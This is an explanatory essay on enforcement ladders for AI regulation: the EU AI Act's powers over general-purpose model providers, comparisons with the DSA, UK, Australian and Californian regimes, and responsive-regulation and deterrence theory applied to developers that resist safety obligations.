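# How regulators can escalate against AI developers who resist safety obligations

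## What an enforcement ladder is, and what powers regulators now hold

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide what to do when a developer does not obey. For example, a country's law might require a company that sells an AI model there to test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and to keep a record of the tests. If the regulator asks for the record and the company refuses, the regulator could write again, fine the company, send its own experts to test the model, order changes to the model or bar it from the country. The regulator has to choose where to start, how long to wait before going further, and what the company could do to end the pressure.

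An enforcement ladder is a planned order of responses to non-compliance, from a request or warning to the heaviest sanction, with conditions for moving up and down. Each response is a rung. The idea comes mainly from responsive regulation, the theory of Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, who argued that a regulator should begin with persuasion and escalate only as far as the firm's conduct requires. A list of penalties in a statute is not enough to make a ladder, because a firm can learn from it the worst penalty it might face but not how the regulator will respond if it refuses to comply.

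On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models in the EU's AI Act of 2024. The Act uses this term for models that can do many different tasks and that firms can build into many products. Providers of the most advanced ones must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include loss of control, cyber offence and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). California has a narrower law, SB 53, aimed at developers of the most advanced models. Britain and Australia regulate online services rather than models, but regulators enforcing their online safety laws have already faced technology firms that will not comply.

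### Kinds of resistance

The simplest way for a developer to resist is to withhold information, either by ignoring a request or by answering only part of it. This is more harmful than it looks, because a regulator that has not seen the safety tests cannot tell whether the dispute is over paperwork or a dangerous model, and so cannot judge how far to escalate.

Other developers dispute that the law applies to them, some in good faith. The AI Act binds any provider that places its model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs a guide to the Act, argues that the duties could also reach a developer that sells only outside the EU, if another firm builds the model into a product and sells it inside the EU. The institute adds that nobody has yet confirmed this reading in practice. A developer in that position needs a ruling on whether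 the Act applies to it, which a heavier fine would not provide.

A developer may also meet each demand some weeks late, which can benefit it nearly as much as refusing if a new model will replace the old one within months. It may ignore a fine, and the regulator's main difficulty is then collecting the money from a company with few assets in the jurisdiction. Or it may leave the market, which is lawful and ends the breach from that day, but the developer can still be fined for its earlier conduct. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the procedural rules for model cases, gives the Commission five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each new investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years.

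A developer resists when it withholds information, refuses a required measure, ignores a penalty or complies only under compulsion. Appealing in good faith while obeying the Commission is not resistance. Before it fines a developer, the Commission must send its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a reply, and open its file to the developer's outside lawyers and experts. The Court of Justice of the European Union can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A developer that uses these rights while complying is following the procedure the legislature laid down. Escalating against it would punish it for going to court and remove the main check on a regulator's mistakes. The Commission does not run out of time during an appeal, because the limitation period stops while the Court reviews the decision.

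### The Commission's powers over models, in order

National authorities enforce the AI Act for most AI systems, meaning finished products such as a hiring tool, while the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). It acts through its AI Office, and in law a reference to one is a reference to the other.

The developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers began a year later so that firms had time to adjust. Models on the market before the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The leading models of late 2026 all came out after 2 August 2025, so this grace period covers only older models and the products that still run on them.

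The enforcement ladder starts with conversation, below any formal power. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as the AI Office's first tool of choice, with formal powers reserved for cases where talking is not enough.

The lowest formal rung is the request for information. *Article 91*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, lets the Commission ask a provider for the documentation that the law requires providers to keep, and for anything else the Commission needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The provider must then answer.

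The Commission can also examine the model itself. *Article 92*, in the European Commission's edition, allows an evaluation if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission may appoint outside experts and may request access through programming interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Under the implementing regulation of July 2026, this may include access to the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), to the infrastructure that hosts it, and at every level available to the developer's own employees. The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logging so that the company cannot see what the evaluators try.

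On paper, this works well against the developer in the opening example, because refusing to hand over safety tests is itself a ground for the regulator to run its own. But the regulator still needs the developer to give it access. The Commission has no power under these articles to enter a model provider's offices or seize a copy of the weights, and if the company refuses access as it refused the documents, the direct consequence is a fine.

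The next step is to require measures from the provider. *Article 93*, in the European Commission's edition, lets the Commission request, "where necessary and appropriate", that a provider take steps to comply with the Act's basic duties on documentation, copyright and representation in the EU; take measures to reduce a systemic risk; or restrict, withdraw or recall its model. Although the Act calls this a request, a provider that does not comply can be fined. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider. If a provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during that dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

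The Commission may require risk-reducing measures only where an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but, oddly, it may require restriction or withdrawal without such a finding. A developer that blocks the evaluation can therefore make it hard for the Commission to use the moderate remedy, even though the drastic one remains formally available. The Commission might instead evaluate the version of the model that any customer can use, but that would reveal little about internal safeguards or unreleased versions.

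### The fine, and a disagreement about its ceiling

Fines come last in the statute, but they back up every earlier power. Sources differ on the maximum fine for refusing to give information. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a general maximum of 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for firms that ignore information requests or deny access for evaluations. The Future of Life Institute describes a single maximum for all violations.

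The institute is right. *Article 101*, in the European Commission's edition, sets a single ceiling of 3% or €15 million for four grounds: infringing the relevant provisions of the Act, failing to answer an information request or answering it falsely, failing to carry out a required measure, and failing to give access for an evaluation. In each case the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The mistake probably came from Article 99(5), reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII*, which sets the lower figures for false information given to national authorities and to the private bodies that certify AI products.

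If the maximum penalty for concealing a breach were a third of the penalty for the breach itself, a developer with bad test results would have a financial reason to hide them. Setting the same maximum for both removes that reason. A developer may still prefer to pay the penalty for concealment if it expects the results to lead to its model being withdrawn.

For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion the arithmetic is short:

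3% × €10 billion = €300 million

This is more than €15 million, so it is the cap. (The €15 million figure only matters for firms with a turnover below €500 million.) For any larger firm, the maximum equals about eleven days of sales. Cottier and colleagues estimated in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024) that the cost of the largest training runs for frontier models, meaning the most capable of their time, had been growing 2.4-fold a year and would pass a billion dollars by 2027. The heaviest fine available against this developer would be roughly a third of the cost of such a run. It would be a serious expense, but smaller than the investment the developer would be protecting by keeping the model on sale.

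Turnover is also an uneven measure of how large a fine a developer can afford. Christoph calculates that for Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would exceed €9 billion, mostly because of revenue that has little to do with selling models. A young laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sold almost nothing would have its fine capped at €15 million.

### Periodic penalties and interim measures

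The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs online platforms, gives the Commission two tools for dealing with firms that stall. The Commission can impose a periodic penalty, which grows each day the firm stays in breach, and it can order interim measures, which take effect before it has finished its case. Whether the AI Act also provides these tools depends on which part of it applies.

The AI Act has no working periodic penalty for models. Article 101 mentions one where it requires the Commission to weigh the gravity and duration of the infringement in setting "the amount of the fine or periodic penalty payment", and the implementing regulation mentions one in its rules on time limits. But the sentence that confers the power to punish covers only fines, and neither text contains a daily rate, a ceiling or a list of the duties that such a payment could enforce. The DSA has a separate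 article that sets out all three. The references in the AI Act and its implementing regulation look like remnants of a borrowed template, and a developer would have strong grounds to challenge a daily penalty based on them.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, took effect on 27 July 2026, as the civil-society project CADE reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). It made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as a chatbot that a laboratory runs on its own model. When supervising these systems, the AI Office can enter business premises, copy records, seal rooms and call on national police if someone obstructs it, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. It can also impose periodic penalties on a firm that defies an investigation, a formal information request,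 an inspection, a corrective order or its own binding commitments.

These payments are capped at 5% of "the average daily income or worldwide annual turnover" per day. The wording is clumsy, but the sensible reading, which matches the DSA, is 5% of average daily turnover. For the developer with €10 billion in annual turnover, the cap is about €1.37 million a day. At that rate, the payments would take 219 days to reach the €300 million that Article 101 allows as a single fine.

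Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation, which entered into force on 10 August 2026, lets the Commission order interim measures against models, a power not found in the AI Act itself. The Commission may order these urgent measures before it opens formal proceedings, where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. They may include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning evidence that looks sufficient at first sight.

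This may be the fastest heavy sanction the Commission has, but its legal basis could be challenged. The Commission adopted the regulation under provisions that let it set "detailed arrangements" for evaluations and fining procedures. A developer could argue that a power to take a product off the market is too important for the Commission to give itself, and that the legislature wrote interim measures into the DSA itself. The Commission's best reply would be that Article 93 already allows it to restrict or withdraw a model where necessary, so the regulation only sets out how to use that power early.

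### Five regimes side by side

Of the laws in the table, the AI Act and SB 53 apply to AI developers as such. The DSA and the British and Australian acts apply to online services, and cover a developer only if it runs a service within their scope. It is not always clear whether a developer does. When Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into the social network X over sexualised images made with the Grok chatbot, it was still assessing whether xAI, which provides Grok, might have breached duties of its own. The AI Act has two rows because the AI Office's powers over models now differ so much from its powers over systems.

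| Regime | Maximum fine | Periodic penalties | Interim measures | Power to exclude | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None in substance | Yes, under the 2026 implementing regulation | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Commission |
| EU AI Act: systems on the provider's own model | 3% or €15 million; 7% or €35 million for prohibited practices | Up to 5% of average daily turnover per day | Provisional restriction or withdrawal | Prohibition, withdrawal or recall | Commission, through the AI Office |
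| EU Digital Services Act (largest platforms) | 6% of worldwide turnover; 1% for failures over information | Up to 5% of average daily turnover per day | Yes, in urgent cases | Temporary blocking, for persistent breaches that involve crimes threatening life or safety | Commission; a national court for blocking |
| UK Online Safety Act | 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater | Yes, at a daily rate | Interim court orders | Court order to internet providers to block access | Ofcom; a court for blocking |
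| Australian Online Safety Act | 150,000 penalty units for a company (A$49.5 million at the 2025 rate) for the gravest breaches | No separate power, but each day of some breaches counts as a new one | Interim injunction | Court order to stop providing a service after repeated breaches | Federal Court, on the eSafety Commissioner's application |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | None | None | None | State court, in a case that only the Attorney General can bring |

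The last column may matter as much as the percentages to a developer deciding whether to resist. The Commission can fine a developer and demand a withdrawal on its own authority, and the developer must go to court to undo the decision. In Australia and California, the regulator must persuade a judge before the developer owes anything. In Britain, Ofcom imposes the fines itself, but a court decides on anything that would cut off a service.

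California's penalties are unusually small. For the developer with €10 billion in turnover, a $1 million penalty is less than an hour's sales. The state could allege several violations at once, and a company may dislike the publicity from a lawsuit more than the penalty, but SB 53 by itself gives the Attorney General no stronger sanctions to escalate to.

### Is exclusion the only heavy sanction?

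For online services, Britain and the EU have usable measures between a capped fine and market exclusion, despite a common worry that AI regulators have none. Market exclusion here means any order that stops a developer offering a model or service in a jurisdiction. A British court can order payment firms or advertisers to stop serving a site without blocking it, which is known as a business disruption measure, and both Ofcom and the Commission can impose penalties that grow each day.

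Under the AI Act, the steps between fining the developer of a general-purpose model and withdrawing the model are required mitigation, binding commitments and partial restriction. The Act does not define the limits of "restrict the making available", but the phrase could mean, for instance, that the developer may keep serving existing business customers but not the public, or must hold back one dangerous feature. The Commission can also fine more than once. A developer that refuses documents, then access, then a required measure gives it three separate grounds for a fine, each with its own 3% ceiling, though penalties must stay proportionate. The Commission has no penalty, however, that grows between fines without a new decision.

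The top rung is also weaker than it looks, because if a developer keeps selling a model after the Commission requests its withdrawal, the AI Act's sanction is another fine under Article 101. The articles on models contain no power to make internet providers, app stores or payment firms cut the developer off. The AI Office has stronger powers over AI systems. It holds the general powers of a market surveillance authority, the kind of body that removes unsafe toys and appliances from sale, and *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that it may rely on them where the amendments do not set out narrower ones. The EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation allows such an authority to require online intermediaries to restrict access to a seller's website, as a last resort against a serious risk.

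The AI Office's options therefore depend a good deal on whether the developer also sells a product of its own. Most large developers do, and an inspection or daily penalty aimed at a developer's chatbot would affect the same management that refused to hand over the model's safety tests. But the AI Office can use its powers over systems only to enforce the rules on systems. At the end of 2026, these consist mainly of the banned practices and the duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI; the rules on high-risk systems do not start to apply until December 2027. A developer that labels its chatbot properly but withholds its model's test results has broken only the rules on models, so it faces only the sanctions attached to those rules.

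## The case for escalating step by step

A regulator with several powers has to decide which to use first. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) argued that it should start with persuasion. They based much of this argument on Braithwaite's years of interviewing managers and watching inspections in coal mines, drug companies and nursing homes. They also wanted the regulator to ease off once the firm complied.

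The managers had mixed motives. Some obeyed the law only when it paid, but most obeyed most of the time because it was the law, and the same person could be public-spirited at one time and greedy at another. Braithwaite saw profit-making nursing homes agree to expensive improvements because an inspector had asked for them, even in places where inspectors never prosecuted anyone. If a regulator only persuades, firms that care only about money will exploit it. Relying only on punishment is also risky, because firms that think of themselves as responsible will resent the regulator and may put their effort into fighting it. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of a taxpayer who makes an honest mistake and, when the auditor treats him as a cheat, tries to win the dispute instead of trying to understand the law.

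The regulator usually cannot tell in advance what motivates a developer, so it has reason to start with persuasion, which is cheaper than punishment. Chester Bowles, who helped run American price controls in the Second World War, estimated that about 20% of firms would obey any rule and 5% would try to evade it. The other 75% would probably obey too, but only if the threat to punish the 5% was convincing. These were an administrator's impressions rather than measurements, but they explain why Ayres and Braithwaite wanted regulators to combine persuasion with punishment. Regulators punish evaders partly so that other firms keep cooperating.

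Persuasion also gives regulators information. Inspectors who arrived as friendly advisers heard about hidden problems from safety directors and nurses, who hoped that an official demand would force head office to pay for repairs. One nursing-home administrator told Braithwaite that without inspectors the staff would have no power over the owner. An AI developer's safety team, which would know far more about the company's models than any outsider, might use a regulator in the same way. Ayres and Braithwaite add that regulators must rely heavily on persuasion where technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up, as it does in AI.

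### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite drew their strategy as an enforcement pyramid, in which the width of each layer shows how often the regulator uses it. Persuasion is the base because it is used most. In their example, the layers above it are, in ascending order, a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of the firm's licence and permanent loss of the licence. They stressed that the pyramid's form mattered more than the specific sanctions, and that other industries would need different ones.

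Ayres and Braithwaite also argued that a more severe sanction at the top of the enforcement pyramid makes regulation gentler overall. If a firm knows that refusal will lead step by step to a penalty it cannot bear, it has good reason to settle while the regulator is still relying on persuasion. But the regulator should keep the threat in the background, because a manager who hears it at every meeting will feel coerced and stop thinking about what is right. Ayres and Braithwaite cite psychological experiments, mostly on children and students, in which heavy rewards and punishments weakened people's own motivation to behave well.

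The evidence for the claim about the tip is suggestive at best. In a study of 96 Australian regulators, Braithwaite and the criminologist Peter Grabosky found a group of agencies that had enormous powers, such as taking over a bank or closing a television station, but almost never used them. Ayres and Braithwaite called these agencies "benign big guns" but conceded that the data could not show whether the agencies achieved their goals. The powers may have gone largely unused because companies obeyed or because the agencies left their industries alone. Braithwaite (2014), in *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory*, later narrowed the claim, accepting that violence at the top of a pyramid can be counterproductive.

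Escalating step by step also removes the benefit of stalling. Ayres and Braithwaite borrow this point from Langbein and Kerwin, who showed that a firm may sensibly delay complying even when compliance costs less than the penalty, because delay postpones the cost and may win concessions. Delay becomes less attractive if each refusal brings a heavier sanction and more frequent inspections. This argument applies best to a developer that answers every request a few weeks late.

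### Scholz's enforcement game

John Scholz, an American political scientist, reached a similar strategy without assuming that firms have a conscience. *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz, 1984) treats enforcement as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by letting the other down but both end up worse off if both do it. The table keeps Scholz's figures, two of which came from real pollution cases in California, but replaces the factory with an AI developer and tons of pollution with units of risk removed. Each cell shows one year's results.

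| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator enforces strictly |
|---|---|---|
| Developer complies | Developer pays $2 million; regulator removes 100 units of risk | Developer pays $4 million; regulator removes 125 units |
| Developer evades | Developer pays $1 million; regulator removes 50 units | Developer pays $3 million; regulator removes 75 units |

A flexible regulator accepts any sound method of testing, while a strict one insists on every formality and goes to court. If the two sides meet only once, each gains by not cooperating, whatever the other does. The developer saves $1 million by evading, and the regulator removes 25 more units by being strict. So the developer evades, the regulator is strict, and the resulting legal battle leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

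This can change when the regulator and the developer deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose the regulator plays tit for tat, starting out flexible in the first year and then copying the developer's last move. The next table shows what four plans would then cost the developer, in millions of dollars. The last column adds up the costs for all future years, with each year's costs counting 80% as much as those of the year before.

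| Developer's plan | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All years, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always comply | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10.0 |
| Evade once, then comply | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 10.6 |
| Evade and comply in turn | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 11.7 |
| Always evade | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 13.0 |

Complying from the start is cheapest. A single evasion saves $1 million this year and costs an extra $2 million next year, so it pays only if the developer counts next year's money at less than half of this year's. Scholz's general condition, restated in costs, is that the developer will cooperate if

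w > the larger of (r − t)/(s − r) and (s − p)/(p − t)

Here w is the weight the developer gives to next year's costs. The other letters are the developer's possible costs: t for evading a flexible regulator, r for mutual cooperation, p for the legal battle and s for complying under strict enforcement. In this example both fractions equal one half, so that is the threshold. Scholz took 20% as a typical cost of capital for an industrial company, which gives a weight of about 0.8, well above the threshold.

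The weight also depends on whether the firm expects to survive until the next round. A young laboratory with an even chance of surviving the year would have a weight of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and would save money by evading. Slow detection also lowers the weight, to 0.64 if the regulator needs two years to discover what the developer did and to 0.41 if it needs four. Tit for tat therefore works only if the regulator learns about evasion fairly soon.

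The game also shows why the regulator must de-escalate when the developer behaves well. Suppose the regulator stays strict forever after one evasion. Complying then costs the developer $4 million a year and evading costs $3 million, so it has no reason to return to compliance. Scholz makes the same criticism of permanent blacklists, which may deter a first offence but leave a firm already listed with nothing to gain by reforming.

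Firms are also more likely to cooperate when the regulator's demands cost them less. In a second example, about workplace safety, Scholz calculated that firms would cooperate if their weight was above 0.67. Letting cooperative firms meet the goal by a method that cost 10% less lowered the threshold to 0.23. Raising the cost of cooperation from $9,400 to $9,550 pushed it to 0.92, which few firms would reach. An AI regulator could apply this by accepting any test that measures the danger properly, and by not adding new demands each time a developer cooperates.

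### When there is only a mild and an extreme punishment

In Scholz's game, the regulator has one punishment, and it is severe enough to work. Suppose instead that the regulator can choose only between a small fine and market exclusion. With the small fine, evading costs the developer $1.5 million in each year after the first, which is still less than the $2 million cost of complying, so the developer will evade every year, however much it cares about the future.

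Suppose exclusion would cost a developer $40 million. If the developer has a weight of 0.8, evasion stops being profitable once the expected cost of each later year exceeds $2.25 million, so a 2% yearly chance of exclusion would be enough. A middle sanction costing $3 million would have to follow evasion more than half the time. On this arithmetic alone, threatening exclusion looks better than threatening the middle sanction.

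But the arithmetic works only if the developer believes in the 2% chance. Ayres and Braithwaite point out that regulators whose only real power is to close a business can seldom use it, because the public and politicians will not accept it except for the gravest offences. They compare this to juries refusing to convict when the only sentence is death. If a developer is sure that no regulator would exclude it for withholding documents, it will put the chance at zero and weigh only the small fine. A regulator could impose the $3 million sanction nearly every time without a political crisis.

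Braithwaite says in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* that the pyramid's main advantage over plain tit for tat is that the regulator can fit its response to each refusal, while the firm has to guess which of several plausible sanctions will come next. This uncertainty works less well against a large company, which can pay lawyers to work out the odds.

### Step-by-step enforcement in the AI Act

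The AI Office started at the base of the pyramid, partly because it did not yet have formal powers. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a client note from the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the office spent the year before August 2026 supporting developers, receiving information from them and holding technical compliance dialogues. In these dialogues, it asks how a developer assesses and reduces systemic risks, and presses for improvements. The European Commission says the AI Office will continue the dialogues and, "if anything, intensify" them now that it has formal powers.

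This is close to what Ayres and Braithwaite recommended, except that the Commission's explanation gives no test or deadline for deciding that a dialogue has failed. Tit for tat depends on the firm knowing how the regulator will respond to its conduct. In an open-ended conversation, a developer can keep promising improvements, and the regulator may find it awkward to say that talking has stopped working. Agreeing at the start on a date for the missing documents would remove most of this difficulty without making the talks less friendly.

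The structured dialogue under Article 93 is a step up. If a developer offers commitments and the Commission makes them binding, the Commission de-escalates in return. Ayres and Braithwaite called a similar arrangement "enforced self-regulation", in which the firm writes its own rules, a public body ratifies them, and the state enforces them if the firm does not. This suits a field where developers know more than officials about what would work.

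Breaking a binding commitment is not a separate ground for a fine under Article 101. The Commission would probably have to show that the developer had also broken one of the Act's duties, or turn the commitment into a required measure and fine the developer for refusing it. Either would take time, so a developer could delay a fine by promising something it did not intend to do. The Commission can reduce this problem by accepting only commitments with dates and results that it can check.

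The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice adds graded treatment. The Code is voluntary and covers transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Christoph notes that its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission said it would focus on checking whether signatories kept to the Code. Developers that had not signed would have to show compliance by other means, and could expect more requests for information and for access to their models. The Commission must also take Code commitments into account when it sets a fine.

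Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, which it said created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to prove compliance on transparency and copyright in some other way. Under the Commission's approach, Meta should receive more questions on every subject the Code covers, and xAI should receive more on transparency and copyright.

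This did not make either company a resisting developer, because the law does not require anyone to sign. The AI Office is justified in asking extra questions because it knows less about how a non-signatory complies, but it should stop once the company has answered them. If it kept asking after receiving full answers, it would be penalizing a lawful choice and showing Meta that cooperation brings no benefit.

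Lighter scrutiny for signatories has the opposite risk, because a developer might sign the Code mainly to attract less attention. In Scholz's game the regulator responds to what a firm does, whereas a signature is only a promise. Scholz noticed that regulators who cannot easily observe violations rely on signs of a good attitude, and so get lower standards than they could with better information. Braithwaite (2002), in *Rewards and Regulation*, adds that firms tend to game rewards from a regulator. The AI Office could guard against this by testing a sample of signatories' claims each year, and by treating a broken Code commitment as a reason to escalate against that company.

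### Objections and replies

Regulators often do not follow the theory of responsive regulation. Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, measured how Australian firms perceived a regulator's reactions and counter-reactions during its investigations. They distinguished a "tit for tat" version of the theory, in which the regulator matches the firm's behaviour, from a "restorative justice" version, in which it tries to repair the relationship and build commitment to the law. They found little sign that the regulator used tit for tat. Where it did, they found slight evidence that firms' behaviour improved and none that their attitudes did. The restorative approach improved attitudes but produced no measurable gain in compliance.

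That is weak support for such an influential theory, although the study relied on firms' own perceptions and could provide little evidence about a strategy the regulator had seldom used. *The Fels Effect*, a related article by the same researchers, Parker and Nielsen, was somewhat more encouraging. It found that firms that saw Australia's competition regulator as both strong and fair had better attitudes and managed compliance better, but only a minority saw the regulator as responsive.

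*Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority* (Mascini and Van Wijk, 2009) used observation, interviews and a survey to study inspectors at work. Inspectors treated similar cases differently, often could not use the enforcement style they thought best, and came across as more coercive than they meant to. The last finding is a problem for step-by-step escalation, because a firm that mistakes a friendly warning for an attack may retaliate against a regulator that was still trying to cooperate.

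The usual reply is better management. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020), a review of the research, concludes that front-line staff need guidance or training, and that without them enforcement risks inconsistency and favouritism. A central office with a few dozen files can provide these more easily than an inspectorate with thousands of shops. It can write down why it escalated against one developer and not another, and have a senior official compare the cases. Braithwaite's *Responsive regulation*, an online summary of the theory, also cites a 2016 systematic review of research on corporate crime by Schell-Busey and colleagues as evidence that responsive regulation works. That review found that combinations of measures did better than single ones, which supports having several measures available but does not show that a regulator must escalate through them in order.

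Christine Parker, an Australian legal scholar, raised a political objection in *The "Compliance" Trap* (2006), a study of how Australia enforced its laws against cartels, in which companies secretly agree on prices. Responsive regulators tell a firm that it has done wrong as well as penalising it. Parker found that this moral message can improve commitment to the law, but backfires where the public and politicians do not regard the offence as serious. Businesses then see the regulator as unfair, and large ones lobby to weaken it. Most regulators avoid this conflict by enforcing softly, and therefore ineffectively.

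A regulator can escape the trap only by winning support for the law itself. *Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (Gezelius, 2019) proposes that tit for tat succeeds to the extent that the regulator can align the law and people's moral views. In AI law, the two are already closer on some obligations than on others. Few people would defend a company that hid tests showing that its model could help to make a biological weapon, but many would not mind an incomplete summary of training data. xAI drew roughly the same distinction when it accepted the safety chapter and left out transparency and copyright. A regulator that expects to use moral pressure should build its early cases on safety and use a more neutral tone for the rest.

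Robert Baldwin and Julia Black, two British scholars of regulation, argued in *Really responsive regulation* (2008) that the pyramid leaves out too much. They said regulators should consider not only whether a firm obeys but also how it thinks, the politics and institutions around the regulator, how the regulator's tools affect one another, whether its strategy is working, and changes in any of these. A firm may fail to comply because it is confused or badly organised, and a heavier fine will not fix that. Moving up the pyramid step by step can also be the wrong response where one failure could be catastrophic.

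Ayres and Braithwaite had anticipated part of this. They wanted regulators to advise an incompetent firm before punishing it, and to stop an irrational one from operating, since no fine would deter it. Braithwaite (2011), in *The essence of responsive regulation*, gives equal place to a pyramid of supports, in which help and encouragement grow as a firm improves. But the more a regulator considers, the harder it is for a firm to predict how the regulator will respond to its next move, and Scholz's result depends on that prediction. A workable compromise is to diagnose the cause of a refusal early, while the sanctions are light, and to escalate more mechanically once the cause is clear.

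The possibility of catastrophe is a harder objection to answer. In the game, a regulator that is evaded once loses 50 units of risk reduction for one year and can recover later. If the evasion could lead to mass casualties, there may be no next round in which to retaliate. Starting with persuasion is therefore defensible when a developer files paperwork late, but much less so when it is about to release a model that it has refused to test.

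Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, makes a different criticism, that the diagram drew attention away from the rest of the theory. Mascini argues that officials liked the pyramid because it justified their professional discretion, and that scholars liked it because it offered a practical way to improve regulation without arguing about politics. Gradual escalation has proved hard to carry out, and the larger questions about how to regulate capitalist economies have been neglected. The criticism applies more to the book's readers than to Ayres and Braithwaite, who gave most of their chapters to other subjects. One of those chapters, on regulators that grow too close to the firms they supervise, is especially relevant to AI.

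### A regulator with only a handful of firms

Responsive regulation developed through the oversight of thousands of mines, factories and nursing homes. The AI Office deals with perhaps a few dozen model providers, and only a handful of them build the most advanced models. Having so few companies to oversee helps in some ways. In Grabosky and Braithwaite's study of 96 agencies, regulators were more cooperative when they had few client companies, oversaw a single industry and sent the same inspectors to the same firms. Scholz reports that America's workplace safety agency had one inspector for every 1,515 sites, while a food division of the Food and Drug Administration had one for every 77. An AI regulator could assign several officials to each large developer, and they could see the company often and remember what it did last time.

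Those conditions also favour capture, in which the regulator comes to serve the industry. Ayres and Braithwaite recognised that the familiarity that lets trust grow also makes it easier for a firm to win over officials. They proposed bringing in public-interest groups as a third party, with access to the regulator's information, a place in negotiations and the power to bring cases themselves. The AI Act's scientific panel can send the Commission alerts, but it consists of appointed experts and cannot prosecute. Technical compliance dialogues take place in private, so outsiders cannot tell whether the AI Office is being patient or soft.

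Having only a few firms in an industry also makes it easier for them to resist together. In Scholz's basic model, each firm decides alone. If firms conspire to evade, the regulator has to spread its enforcement budget more thinly, so each evader faces less pressure. Among hundreds of firms, at least one usually breaks the agreement. Five developers could agree much more easily to refuse the same request, especially if each feared that disclosure would help its rivals. The regulator's best protection is to ask for things that a responsible developer would also want its competitors to do.

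Bowles's percentages are of little use in an industry this small, because one stubborn company out of five is 20% of the industry and may account for much more of the risk. The regulator also can't practise on small offenders and let word spread. Ayres and Braithwaite advise regulators to build a reputation through one well-chosen case, escalated patiently and with plenty of warning, since an agency with great powers is most vulnerable the first time it tries to use them. The AI Office's first opponent is likely to be one of the richest companies in the world. A flat refusal to hand over documents would make a better first case than a disputed judgement about systemic risk, because the facts are simple and the developer can end the matter at any time by handing them over.

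## The case for strict sanctions early, or a licence before release

Starting with persuasion takes time, and with some releases that delay can do lasting damage. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and an order to withdraw the model a month later will not remove the copies. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) argue in *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide for American lawmakers, that prevention is worth more when harm is hard to reverse or comes too fast for a later remedy, as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure might. They add that prevention requires the regulator to predict the harm, and that the regulator may restrict too much because the technology has so many uses.

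A developer that skips the required tests can start selling its new model sooner, and this financial incentive is another reason for regulators to begin with something stronger than a warning letter.

### Becker's condition

Gary Becker, an American economist, set out the theory behind this worry in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). He treated an offender as someone who weighs the gain from breaking the law against the likely cost. For an offender who cares only about the average result, a penalty deters when

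p × F > g

Here p is the chance that the offender pays, F is the penalty and g is the gain from the breach.

Take the developer with a turnover of €10 billion, whose maximum fine under the AI Act is €300 million. Suppose it could release a model three months sooner by skipping the tests, and each month is worth €40 million in profit. Its gain is €120 million, so the fine looks ample. But the regulator must first discover the breach, then prove it and then win the appeal. If the chances of those steps are 40%, 50% and 50%, the sum is

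p = 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1

p × F = 0.1 × €300 million = €30 million

The developer stands to gain €120 million from the breach at an expected cost of €30 million, so the breach is profitable. To deter this developer, the regulator would have to raise the chance of a fine above 40%, or the fine itself above €1.2 billion, four times the legal maximum. If the fine would arrive three years later, and the developer values each year's money at 80% of the year before, as in Scholz's game, the expected cost falls to about €15 million.

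The cap on the fine also means that a developer that has decided to break the rule has no financial reason to stop. Even one month of early sales earns €40 million, more than the whole expected fine, and each further month earns another €40 million without raising the fine, which is already at the cap.

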